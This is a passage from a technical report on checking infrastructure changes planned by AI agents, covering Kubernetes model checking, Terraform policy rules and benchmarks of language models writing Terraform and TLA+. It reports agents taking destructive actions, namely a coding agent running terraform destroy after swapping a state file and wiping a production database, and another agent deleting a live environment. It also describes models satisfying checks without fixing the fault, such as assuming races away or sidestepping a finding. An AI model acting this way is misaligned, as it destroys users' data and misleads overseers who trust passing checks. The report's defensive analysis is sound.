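| What goes wrong | Oscillates? | Smallest failing cluster | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| High CPU use at start-up makes the autoscaler add pods up to its maximum | No | 1 machine, 3 pods | 150+ pods |
| An updated file omits the number of pods, so it drops to the default of one | No | 1 machine, 2 pods | 3 pods |
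| Two spreading rules leave no place for the sixth pod | No | 3 machines, 6 pods | 3 machines, 6 pods |
| Busy pods keep landing on the same machine and crashing it | Yes | 2 machines, 5 pods | Unknown |
| The descheduler removes duplicate pods that the scheduler puts back | Yes | 2 machines, 4 pods | 5 machines, 10 pods |
| Pods stay bunched together after maintenance, and machine failures then remove too many | No | 2 machines, 2 pods | 3 machines, 3 pods |
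| A pod's settings assign it to a machine that rejects it | Yes | 1 machine, 1 pod | 5 pods |
| The descheduler enforces conflicting soft rules | Yes | 3 machines, 6 pods | 5 machines, 10+ pods |

For each case they also made a corrected version with small changes to the configuration. Kivi found all eight failures and raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. The running time, measured on a 2021 laptop, depended mostly on how many clusters Kivi had to check:

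| What Kivi checked | Running time |
|---|---|
| One cluster of fixed size, up to 100 machines | About 5 seconds or less |
| All combinations up to the limit | Usually under 100 seconds, and at most 25 minutes |
| All combinations without the limit (three cases) | Over 10,000 seconds by 50 machines |

Agents' plans often concern a cluster of known size, so the fast checks on single clusters matter for them. A team could check the actual cluster as well as smaller ones to catch some failures that appear only at scale.

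Kivi's detection of all eight failures is limited evidence, because the same eight cases determined the limit on cluster size, so the search was certain to include a failing cluster for each. The evidence on false alarms comes from eight configurations that Kivi's own developers wrote. Liu and colleagues spoke to dozens of operators, who confirmed that such failures worried them but couldn't share details. It is therefore unknown how often Kivi would be wrong about a new plan.

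A comparison with real clusters is more convincing. Liu and colleagues reproduced seven of the failures in Kubernetes and compared the order of events in the logs with the order in Kivi's counterexamples. Five matched completely, including the descheduler loop, and a sixth matched 97.8%. The start-up case matched only 81.6%, partly because the model leaves out a delay that Kubernetes imposes before the autoscaler removes pods.

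Kivi also helped expose two faults in the descheduler's code. Users already knew about both failures, but their discussion had focused on ways to work around them in the configuration:

- The descheduler considers each spreading rule separately. If it considered them together, it would see that no placement satisfies both rules in the five-machine cluster, and it would evict nothing.
- When it removes duplicate pods, it counts full machines as available, so it evicts pods that have nowhere else to go.

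Liu and colleagues reported both faults to the descheduler's developers. They were able to find them because they modelled the source code, so the model reproduced the faults. A model of the descheduler's intended behaviour could have passed the check.

### What each new plan has to supply

Agents already change Kubernetes clusters. *KubeIntellect* (2025), for instance, describes language-model agents with tools for applying configuration files. The usual automatic checks inspect the files themselves. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) counts a language model's repair as correct if the file has a valid structure and no longer triggers any rule in a set of detection tools. The files behind the five-machine loop could pass such a test, because each setting is valid and the problem comes from how the controllers respond to the settings together.

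With Kivi, engineers model the controllers once, and each plan supplies only a configuration and a sequence of events. Suppose an agent proposes to start enforcing soft spreading rules and then take a machine down for maintenance. The check needs the new descheduler settings, a maintenance event and the property that evictions stop. Kivi has templates for all of these, so nobody has to write Promela.

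The shared templates also fix the size of each step, so an agent can't get a vacuous pass by merging steps. It could still get one by leaving out an event such as a machine failure, so the team should set the list of events itself.

Kivi's templates don't cover every plan. They omit disruption budgets, so Kivi would miss the case in the Kubernetes documentation where a budget prevents a machine from being emptied. They also omit StatefulSets, which teams commonly use to run databases, and the controllers' retries and error handling.

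An agent that responds to live problems acts as another controller, and Kivi has no template for that either. *ARBITER* (2026), which describes an agent system for fixing slow applications on Kubernetes, requires the system's actions to avoid oscillation and cascading repair loops. Checking this in advance would need explicit rules for the agent's behaviour. If the model allowed any action at any time, Spin would always find a run in which the agent adds a pod, removes it and adds it again.

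The system in *A Conflict-Aware Resource Management Framework for the Computing Continuum* (2025) instead detects conflicts at runtime, flagging one when it has to reapply the same settings repeatedly. This needs no model of the controllers, but it finds a conflict only after the cluster has started changing back and forth.

### Who keeps the shared model current

Liu and colleagues built their model from Kubernetes 1.26 and published the code. Kubernetes 1.36, released in April 2026, changed how controllers handle stale data, meaning an out-of-date view of the cluster. Stale data can make a controller act wrongly, act too late or fail to act (Kubernetes, 2026). The work continues in version 1.37 (Kubernetes, *KEP-5647*, 2025). Kivi's controllers read the shared variables directly, so their data is never stale, and the model includes neither this problem nor the new protections against it.

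Teams that share a model can also share the kind of upkeep that took MongoDB weeks, but someone still has to update the model for every release. The developers of each controller are best placed to do this because they know what they have changed. If they don't do it, the cloud provider or the team that runs the cluster has to. Whoever does the update, the team has to confirm that the model matches the cluster's version of Kubernetes before relying on a passing result.

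Many teams also install operators, which are extra controllers that manage particular applications such as databases. Operators fail too, and Gu (2026) studied 412 real failures across 13 popular ones. Each operator would need its own template, written by its vendor or by the team that uses it.

In *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), for example, the developers did this modelling themselves. They redesigned the chain of controllers that starts pods and used TLA+ to verify that the cluster eventually runs the desired number. Their argument assumes that the controllers can all communicate infinitely often, each time for long enough to pass messages along the whole chain. This plays the same role as a fairness assumption.

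*Kamera*, a newer research toolkit, avoids much of the upkeep by model-checking the controllers' actual code, so a new release doesn't require rewriting a separate model. It supports only controllers built with a single library, and its developers don't yet recommend it for production use.

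## Terraform run by agents: a deleted production system and the checks that exist

Kivi explores the possible runs of a cluster before anyone changes it. Most checks on Terraform are simpler. They apply fixed rules to the configuration files or to the list of changes that Terraform computes from them. One such rule would have stopped an agent from deleting the production system of an online course platform in February 2026, but it would have missed the mistake made about an hour earlier that led to the deletion.

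### The deletion at DataTalks.Club

The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a small website to AWS. He already used Terraform to run the DataTalks.Club course platform, and he added the website to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he told it to go ahead.

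This is what happened on the evening of February 26:

1. Around 10 p.m., Claude ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` on Grigorev's new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform had no record of the course platform and started building it again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of them.
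3. He asked Claude to identify these duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer, including the state file, and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude reported that it couldn't finish the deletion that way and would run `terraform destroy`, which it considered cleaner because Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run.

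`terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file, and the old state file listed the course platform. By about 11 p.m. the database, the private network, the server cluster and the load balancers were gone. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

The automated backups were gone too. Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and support found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

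Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Grigorev, whom Nolan (2026) interviewed for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Anthropic had not responded by the time the article appeared. Grigorev's account seems fairly reliable because he blames himself for relying too much on the agent and gives specific times and commands.

### What a check could have found at each step

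The first plan contained only creations, so a rule against deleting production databases would have passed it. A model checker that took its initial state from the state file would also have passed it, because its model would have contained no production database to delete. The check would have passed vacuously even with a perfectly written model, because the data was wrong.

The wording of the property matters because an empty model, which has no database to delete, satisfies "No step deletes the production database". The property "The production database exists in every state" would have failed in the first state, before any step, and the failure would have alerted Grigorev to a problem with the state file. A check could also have compared the plan with the live AWS account and found that the platform already existed. Grigorev noticed the problem from the length of the list, but only after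 `apply` had started.

The clean-up with the command-line tool had no Terraform plan, so no check on Terraform plans would have run. The clean-up needed a list of resources Claude was allowed to delete. The state file from the cancelled `apply` should have provided that list, since it recorded what Terraform had just created.

Replacing that state file changed nothing in the cloud, so a monitor that watched requests to AWS would have recorded no event. But with the old file in place, the next command, `terraform destroy`, removed the platform instead of the duplicates, which it would have removed with the newer file, much as Claude had said.

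A model checker could find this error if the model let the state file change. The model would need only two steps, "replace the state file" and "destroy everything the state file lists", and production is destroyed only if the replacement comes first. But a model based on Claude's description of its own plan would probably have a step called "delete the duplicates", and that model would pass the check in either order.

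Terraform's protection against stale plans might have helped as well. If Claude had saved a destroy plan before replacing the state file, Terraform would have refused to apply that plan afterwards.

The last step was the easiest to stop. A plan for `terraform destroy` would have listed the production database as a deletion. A rule a few lines long could have rejected that plan, so model checking would have added nothing at this step.

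### Rules against deletion, and where to put them

Such rules often run in Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose program for checking data against policies. Terraform can export a saved plan as structured data that lists each resource and whether Terraform will create, update or delete it. OPA then applies rules written in Rego, its policy language, to that data.

The Open Policy Agent (OPA) tutorial *Terraform* scores each plan by its "blast radius". Deleting an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) adds 100 points, creating one adds 10, and changing one adds 1. For a single server, the same actions add 10, 1 and 1. OPA approves plans that score below 30. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while a plan that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and needs a person's approval.

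The tutorial's rules can also pass a dangerous plan. They give points only for changes to groups and servers, so a plan that only deletes a database scores zero and passes. Another rule is meant to reject any change to IAM, AWS's system of access permissions, but it matches only a resource type named exactly `aws_iam`. Terraform's real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_group`, so the rule never applies. These are teaching examples, but a team that copied them would have a check that looks stricter than it is. Testing each rule on a plan that should fail would expose both gaps.

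OPA also can't examine values that become available only when Terraform applies the plan, such as the ID of a server that doesn't exist yet.

Cost is rarely a reason to go without such rules. The free edition of HCP Terraform, a hosted service, includes a set of up to five policies, according to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*. But rules protect a system only if the agent can't bypass them. Grigorev's agent ran Terraform directly on his computer, where it could have run `terraform destroy` without going through OPA.

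Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes it reject any plan that would destroy a particular resource, and also blocks `terraform destroy`. But the setting is part of the resource's entry in the configuration, and HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns that it stops working if someone removes the entry. The next `apply` then destroys the resource. An agent that removes an entry it considers unused could therefore delete a protected database.

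AWS's deletion protection is harder to bypass by accident, because AWS enforces it on every request from the web console, the command line or a program (AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018)). It would have blocked the database deletion whichever tool Claude used. AWS turns it on by default for databases created in the console, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, so an engineer who creates one with Terraform should set it explicitly. One command turns it off without an outage. If the agent's permissions include that command, the protection will still stop a careless deletion, but the agent could turn it off and then delete the database, so it makes sense to reserve the command for a person.

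The same documentation explains why Grigorev's backups disappeared. A deletion request specifies whether AWS should take a final snapshot and whether it should keep the automated backups. If it requests neither, the customer keeps only manual snapshots and any backups copied to another region. AWS support may still be able to recover a database for up to six days. A policy could reject any database deletion that doesn't keep a final snapshot, which would be useful when a plan has to delete a database.

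Grigorev has since turned on both kinds of deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage, and set up backups outside Terraform. Every day, an automated job restores the previous night's backup and runs a query on it. He no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan himself. This should prevent a repeat, but he loses much of the time the agent was saving him.

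### The Cost Explorer interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Standard carried a Reuters summary of the report, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* attributes the account to four people familiar with the matter.

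Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event briefly interrupted one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for production access. It denied the newspaper's claim of a second such event.

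The two accounts differ more on who was to blame than on what happened. Gizmodo reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but that the engineer it was working with had broader permissions. Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro chose the deletion. The agent could have made a poor plan and also had no check to stop it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how common such incidents are. Nolan describes an internal Amazon document from March that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that this reference was gone from the document by the time of the meeting it was prepared for. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI.

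If a plan deletes and recreates an environment, a check that compares the infrastructure before and after would find almost no difference, even though the service is down in between. A rule that flags deletions would catch the plan, and a model checker would find that the invariant "the service is available" fails right after the deletion.

Terraform's `create_before_destroy` option avoids this gap for a single resource by creating the replacement first. HashiCorp leaves it off by default because many resource types need a unique name, so the old and new versions can't exist together.

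### How well language models write Terraform

Neither incident is known to have involved a badly written configuration file. Most of the research on agents and Terraform, though, concerns the writing of files. Researchers usually judge the result with several layers of checks:

| Check | What it finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Text that Terraform can't parse | A missing bracket |
| Provider schema | Resources or settings that the cloud doesn't offer | An invented setting for a database |
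| Security scanner | Known insecure settings | An unencrypted disk |
| Computed plan | Problems that appear when Terraform works out the changes | A required value that nobody supplied |
| Policy rules | Changes or settings that break the team's own rules | A deleted database |

A provider is the plugin that connects Terraform to a particular cloud, and its schema defines what a configuration may contain. The command `terraform validate` covers the first two rows.

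Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, used 186 tasks for AWS. Each task describes some infrastructure in English and comes with a policy in Rego that a correct answer must satisfy. An answer has to pass `terraform validate`, then `terraform plan`, then the policy. The table shows how many answers failed at each stage:

| Language model and method | Failed validation | Failed planning | Failed policy | Passed everything |
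|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model | 144 | 7 | 9 | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o, able to look up documentation | 27 | 19 | 9 | 70.4% |
| The same, with up to three retries | 8 | 7 | 14 | 84.4% |
| The same, and shown the policy | 1 | 9 | 3 | 93.0% |

On each retry, the language model received the error messages from the failed check. This mostly helped on the first retry or not at all. GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks within two attempts and used up all its attempts on 16%. Policy failures rose from 9 to 14 because files that had previously failed validation or planning reached the policy check.

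Those 14 failures reflect problems with the policies more than with GPT-4o. Eleven disappeared when Jouini showed it the policy text, because the policies required particular names, such as "example", that were not in the task. Jouini traced the other three to faults in the benchmark, including rules that contradict themselves. A team that writes properties for a model checker can make the same mistakes, and a correct plan will then fail the check.

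Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested whether valid Terraform files are also secure. They gave seven language models 17 scenarios involving storage, encryption keys and networks. They wrote six versions of each prompt, with or without an example and with three levels of detail about security, and ran each version five times, which produced 510 files per model. They then scanned the valid files with Trivy for misconfigurations of at least medium severity, and with Checkov against a longer list of recommended practices.

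| Language model | Valid | Valid files that can be planned | Pass Trivy | Pass Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The last two columns cover only valid files written with the most detailed prompts, which named the scanners' rules and the settings they require. The four language models differ much more in security than in validity, so `terraform validate` is a poor guide to whether a file is safe. In 346 of the 413 planning failures, the file declared a variable but never gave it a value.

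The Checkov figures overstate the problem because a file fails if it breaks any rule. The most common failures were for storage that didn't send event notifications or keep a copy in another region, and a small team may have good reasons to skip both. Vargas and colleagues also suggest that files passing only Trivy may be acceptable outside production.

They then showed each language model the scanners' findings and let it revise its files once. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, but its pass rate on Checkov reached only 2.8%. The comparison is rough because the second round excluded files that had already passed both scanners.

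*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested repairs instead of new files. The benchmark has 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files from Checkov's own test suite, each with a known fault. Three language models each tried to repair every file in three ways, for a total of 630 runs. A repair counted as verified if the file still parsed, the original finding was gone, and Checkov reported no new kind of finding.

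The results for Terraform were:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general request to fix the problem | 46% | 44% | 50% |
| The exact rule and resource, with a fixed answer format | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| The same, with Checkov's feedback and up to two retries | 92% | 68% | 70% |

In one case, Sonnet turned off the server's public address instead of fixing the fault, which was an unencrypted disk. That change looks like a security improvement, and a hurried reviewer might have accepted it. Checkov still reported the disk, and Sonnet fixed it on the second attempt. Of Opus's 46 successful repairs, 17 came on the first attempt, 28 on the second and one on the third. Across both kinds of file, a verified repair by Opus with feedback cost about five cents.

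Some of this success may come from learning what satisfies Checkov, since the same program gave the feedback and judged the answer. A language model could also meet all three conditions by removing the faulty resource from the file, because the file would still parse, the original finding would be gone and no new one need appear. Chauhan measured how much of each file had changed but didn't reject large changes. If the removed resource described a live database, the next `terraform apply` would delete the database, even with `prevent_destroy` turned on. Chauhan doesn't report a repair like this, but a team that used the same conditions to approve repairs automatically would also need to check the computed plan for deletions.

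None of the three benchmarks measures how often an agent would damage a running system. Jouini asked for new infrastructure, as did Vargas and colleagues, so there was nothing to delete. Chauhan never computed a plan. Newer language models have overtaken the ones tested, so current agents would probably have higher pass rates. The benefit of precise feedback seems more likely to hold for newer models, since it appeared in all three studies.

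### Safe before, safe after, unsafe in between

A plan can pass every check in these benchmarks and still cause harm while it runs. *Analyzing Infrastructure as Code to Prevent Intra-update Sniping Vulnerabilities*, by Lepiller, Piskac and colleagues, describes a web service that returns harmless public information to anyone. An update changes the service to return private user data and require a login. If the data change takes effect first, anyone can read the private data until the login requirement is in place.

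| What happens | Data returned | Login required | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Public | No | No |
| The service starts returning user data | Private | No | Yes |
| The login requirement takes effect | Private | Yes | No |

The files are valid and secure both before and after the update. The list of changes has two updates and no deletions, so a blast-radius rule would be unlikely to flag it. But unless the engineer declares that one change depends on the other, the tool may make them in either order or at the same time. If the data changes first, anyone can read it, typically for seconds to minutes. Lepiller and colleagues reproduced the problem on AWS and Google Cloud. Google acknowledged it but told them that users are responsible for securing their own deployments.

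Their tool, Häyhä, statically checks for such gaps before an update. It reads the old and new configurations for CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, and works out which components can reach each other and with what protection. It then combines them into a single graph that covers every possible intermediate state. If a component could be less protected during the update than the configurations specify, Häyhä reports it and suggests declaring a dependency. Some warnings may be false because the graph can include states that never occur. Häyhä runs fast enough to be part of an ordinary deployment process.

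A declared dependency solves the problem only if one tool makes both changes. Suppose Terraform manages the login requirement and a separate deployment tool updates the service's code. Terraform's plan looks like an improvement because it adds a login, and the deployment tool has only the new code, which has passed its tests. The order in which the agent runs the two tools determines whether the data is exposed, and neither tool checks that order.

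Now suppose the agent gets this right and adds the login before it updates the code. At about the same time, a second agent fixes an unrelated problem by restoring an older copy of the service's settings, from before the login requirement. Restoring the old settings can happen at three points:

| Order of changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Restore old settings, require login, return private data | Safe |
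| Require login, restore old settings, return private data | Exposed after the third change |
| Require login, return private data, restore old settings | Exposed after the third change |

Two of the three orders expose the data, and this time the exposure lasts until somebody notices. Each agent's plan would pass if checked on its own. DynamoDB's Enactors failed in a similar way when one of them applied an old plan over a newer one.

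The login requirement could also fail to take effect without anyone interfering. *RIVA* (2026), which deals with differences between real infrastructure and its configuration, notes that subtle bugs can leave a resource with missing or incorrect settings while the provider reports no error. In that case, an agent would expose the data even if it waited for Terraform to report success before updating the code. A safer plan would send a request without a login and continue only if the service refused it.

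A model checker can cover all of these cases with one invariant, that the service never returns private data without a login:

□¬(data is private ∧ login is not required)

The model has two yes-or-no variables, so it has four possible states, which TLC would check almost instantly. But TLC would find the last three failures only if the engineer had modeled the deployment tool, the second agent and a login change that silently fails, none of which appears in Terraform's plan.

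## How often language models write a correct specification

TLC could find the exposed login only if someone had included the second agent and the silent failure in the specification. When an agent writes the specification for its own plan, a language model makes those choices, and the person approving the plan may see only that TLC found no error. How far that person can rely on the result depends on how often language models write correct specifications, and "correct" can mean four different things.

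### Four levels of correctness

| Level | Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | Is the text valid TLA+? | SANY, the TLA+ parser |
| It runs | Can TLC explore the model without an error? | TLC |
| The properties hold | Does every reachable state or run satisfy them? | TLC |
| It matches what people meant | Do the model and properties describe the real plan and the real requirement? | No program on its own |

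Suppose a plan copies a customer database to a new server and then deletes the old one. The operator wants no customer data to be lost, and a language model writes this:

```
Init   == copied = FALSE /\ deleted = FALSE
Copy   == copied' = TRUE /\ UNCHANGED deleted
Delete == copied /\ deleted' = TRUE /\ UNCHANGED copied
Next   == Copy \/ Delete
NoLoss == deleted => copied
```

In TLA+, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. With a header and a declaration of the two variables, this parses and runs. TLC finds three reachable states, and `NoLoss` holds in all of them.

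Customers keep placing orders while the plan runs. An order that arrives after the copy and before the deletion exists only in the old database, so the deletion destroys it. The model has no step for an order, so TLC can't find this error. A better model would add a variable, `missing`, that is true whenever the old database holds something the new one lacks. The copy sets it to false, and a new order sets it back to true. The property becomes "the old database is never deleted while something is missing", and TLC finds a violation in three steps: copy, order, delete.

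The name `NoLoss` makes the first version more dangerous because a reviewer who sees "NoLoss: passed" has no reason to look further. Checking the syntax of a translation is routine, but *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of work on translating English into logic, calls checking the meaning an open challenge.

### Specifications written from English

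In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested the first three levels. They collected 403 published specifications that pass TLC, each with a configuration file that sets the specification's constants and names the properties to check. For the main test they used 100 of these, all describing systems with more than one reachable state. Each language model got a short English description of the system and one attempt to write the specification. They ran the answer through SANY and then through TLC, using the original configuration file.

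| Language model | Passes TLC | Parses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 23% |

Mismatched names partly explain the low pass rates. In one task, which describes a clock that counts from 1 to 12, the answer parsed, but TLC couldn't start. The answer named its main formula `Spec` where the configuration file used `HC`, and it added a constant that the file didn't set. Mismatches like these account for 61 of Opus 4.5's 84 failures. When the researchers supplied the names, its score rose from 16% to 26%. An agent that writes both files can choose matching names, so 16% is too low an estimate for that use.

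The scores are also too generous in one respect. The configuration file only names the properties, and the language model's text defines them, so a weak definition can pass. The three commercial language models produced 30 passes between them. In nine, the specified system never left its initial state. In another nine, the properties checked only that each variable held the right kind of value. That leaves 12 meaningful passes in 300 attempts, or 4%.

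Bisharat and colleagues also report a stricter figure of 1.7%, which is harder to interpret. They replaced each invariant with the constant TRUE and counted a pass as meaningful only if the TLC check then failed. But TRUE holds in every state, so weakening an invariant can't by itself make a passing check fail. The check can fail if the specification also uses the same formula elsewhere, as in the clock example, where one formula is both the initial condition and the invariant. The result therefore depends more on how the file is organised than on whether the property matters.

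The commercial language models passed 25% of the basic tasks and 2% of the intermediate and advanced ones. Basic tasks involve a single process and simple data, while any task with fairness or temporal properties counts as advanced. The three-replica upgrade would count as advanced because its liveness property needs fairness on three kinds of step.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, covered 30 language models. The researchers assembled 205 specifications but could test on only 26, because they had set most aside as examples and for tuning. In the main result, 8.6% of answers passed TLC. That figure covers 25 models that anyone can download, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama and Qwen, and only the one prompting style that produced any passes, in which the prompt explained the parts of a specification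 in turn.

Results varied widely around that average, with the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 passing 14 of the 26 tasks. The other three prompting styles scored zero, which the paper attributes to missing modules and conflicting directories. Those could be faults in the test setup, so the comparison between styles is unreliable. The five commercial language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were tested with only one of these three styles, so the study provides little evidence about how well they write specifications.

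### Specifications written from real code

*SysMoBench* (2026) instead tests language models on writing a TLA+ model of an existing concurrent or distributed system. Its eleven systems range from a simple lock in an operating system to etcd, the database where Kubernetes keeps its records. In the standard setup, the language model receives the source code and a list of the actions to include and leave out. That list already supplies much of the judgement needed to write a TLA+ model.

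The benchmark also comes closer to the fourth level, because it compares the generated specification with logs from the running system. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, a May 2026 article by the benchmark's developers, explains why they wanted this comparison. They had asked Claude to specify etcd's version of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. The answer parsed, ran and looked polished, but it was essentially the specification printed in the original Raft paper, with very little specific to etcd.

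Eleven newer language models scored close to 100% on syntax. They averaged about 46% for agreement with the logs and 41% for the invariants, although Gemini 3.1 reached 81% for the invariants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on simple locks but scored only 25% overall on two of the distributed systems.

Claude Sonnet made two plausible mistakes in its specification of ZooKeeper, a service that helps programs coordinate. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and a server's new vote replaces its old one. The specification kept both votes, a common pattern in textbooks, so it could count votes that had been replaced and reach states that the real system never enters. It also ignored any message from a later election round than the server's own, whereas a real server moves to the later round and then handles the message. This mistake removed states that the real system enters in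 every election.

In the benchmark's first runs, the formal models written by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 violated about 8% of the safety properties and 42% of the liveness properties. The higher rate of liveness failures matters for infrastructure plans because a wrong model of waiting and retrying can lead a checker to accept a plan that never finishes or reject one that would.

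Newer results come from *Specula*, the system whose agents write a model from code and repair it against logs. Its developers, who also built SysMoBench, compared it with ordinary coding agents on five other systems, including MongoDB. They hand-wrote the invariants used for the quality scores.

| Setup | Runs | Agrees with logs | Invariants hold | Overall score | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
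| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 79% | 70% | 84% | 81% | 2 |
| The same, with TLA+ tools | 82% | 75% | 82% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 93% | 10 |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 51% | 17% | 47% | 0 |

An ordinary agent now scores 81%, so the figures from early 2026 are out of date. The last column is more useful to someone approving a plan, because a model can agree with every log and still omit the behaviour that contains a bug. The ordinary agent's models scored well but helped find only two of at least 62 bugs. The developers say these models often left out the behaviour in which the bugs occurred, and that the agent checked fewer invariants.

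Specula got better results but cost more, at $29 to $168 to check each of the five systems, compared with $2 to $6 for the ordinary agent. Across 48 systems, it took a median of 3.7 hours and $57 per system and found a total of 249 bugs, 207 of them new. Developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. One was a deadlock that had existed for at least five years in the library that GCC, a widely used compiler, supplies for parallel programs.

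Specula's first attempts were often wrong. It had to repair its model for all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36. Of the violations that TLC found and Specula tried to reproduce in the real program, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% came from mistakes in the model or the invariants. A team that checks agents' plans could face a similar share of false alarms. Specula can check each violation by running the program, but the team couldn't safely run a plan in production to see whether it deletes anything, so it would need a test environment.

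Only 0.9% of Specula's invariants are liveness properties. Specula mostly relies on TLC's deadlock check, which would miss an agent that keeps retrying forever.

### Why the scores differ so much

Scores of 16% and 100% can both be accurate because the tasks have little in common. In TLA+-Bench, a language model had one attempt, couldn't see TLC's error messages and had to guess names. Specula's agents could read a whole codebase, run TLC and try again for hours. In Specula's comparison, giving the ordinary agent the official TLA+ tools barely changed its score, which suggests that knowledge of the language was no longer the obstacle. The improvement came from testing the TLA+ model against the running system and repairing the model.

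The language models tested also differ in age. Demirbas reviewed *SysMoBench* in March 2026 and found that the models in the original paper already felt dated. By October, several newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of machine-checked mathematical proofs. Results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are therefore a poor guide to how well current language models write TLA+. They may still show what remains difficult, because a proof starts from a written statement, whereas some of a plan's requirements are known only to the operator.

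### What practitioners have found

Hillel Wayne, who runs TLA+ workshops for companies, tried Claude 3.7 on the language and calls language models an immense "force multiplier" in *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (Computer Things, 2025). Claude fixed syntax errors that the parser reports unclearly, summarised counterexamples of more than 20 steps, and handled chores such as listing the variables that each step leaves unchanged. It could also write the formula for a property when given a precise description in English.

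Claude did worse when Wayne asked it to think of properties, and most of its suggestions were trivial. When TLC found a race between two processes, Claude often proposed allowing the race or adding an assumption that races don't happen. In the database example, such an assumption would be that no customer orders anything during the migration. The plan would then pass the check even though it could still lose orders.

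By March 2026, about 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub mentioned Claude. Wayne was less enthusiastic about what beginners did with it. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, he examines an Alloy model of a system that imports security data. The model defines an import as allowed if the policy accepts unsigned data or the data is signed. It then asserts that unsigned data is refused when the policy doesn't accept it. This assertion only restates the definition, so it can't fail for any interesting reason. Wayne sees this problem in almost every specification that a language model has written. The properties catch a forgotten condition, but not an error that takes two processes and several steps to occur. He and a client also couldn't get Claude to write a good liveness property, even with explicit instructions, though he added that all this might be obsolete by June.

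He also noticed that experts get better properties from the same tools. This is a problem for infrastructure teams because people who can't write a specification themselves are the most likely to let an agent write it.

Andrew Helwer has worked on several contracts to specify a company's system in TLA+, each lasting one to three months. In *A supposedly worthwhile contract I'll never do again* (2025), he suspects that nobody ever opened the finished specifications again. The useful part was the meetings, where he would ask what the system should do in some situation and the developers would often realize they hadn't thought of it. By the end he understood the system better than they did, and he took that understanding with him when he left.

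If a language model writes the specification, its users could miss the kind of bugs that Amazon's engineers found just by writing specifications themselves. This probably matters less for a plan that runs once than for a service that engineers will maintain for ten years, because the operator of a one-time plan mainly needs to know whether it deletes the wrong thing. Some of Helwer's method can still work when a model writes the specification.

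If an agent finds a gap while writing the model, it can ask the operator a question such as "What happens to orders placed after the copy?" Otherwise, it might pick an answer itself and continue.

### Ways to catch a wrong model

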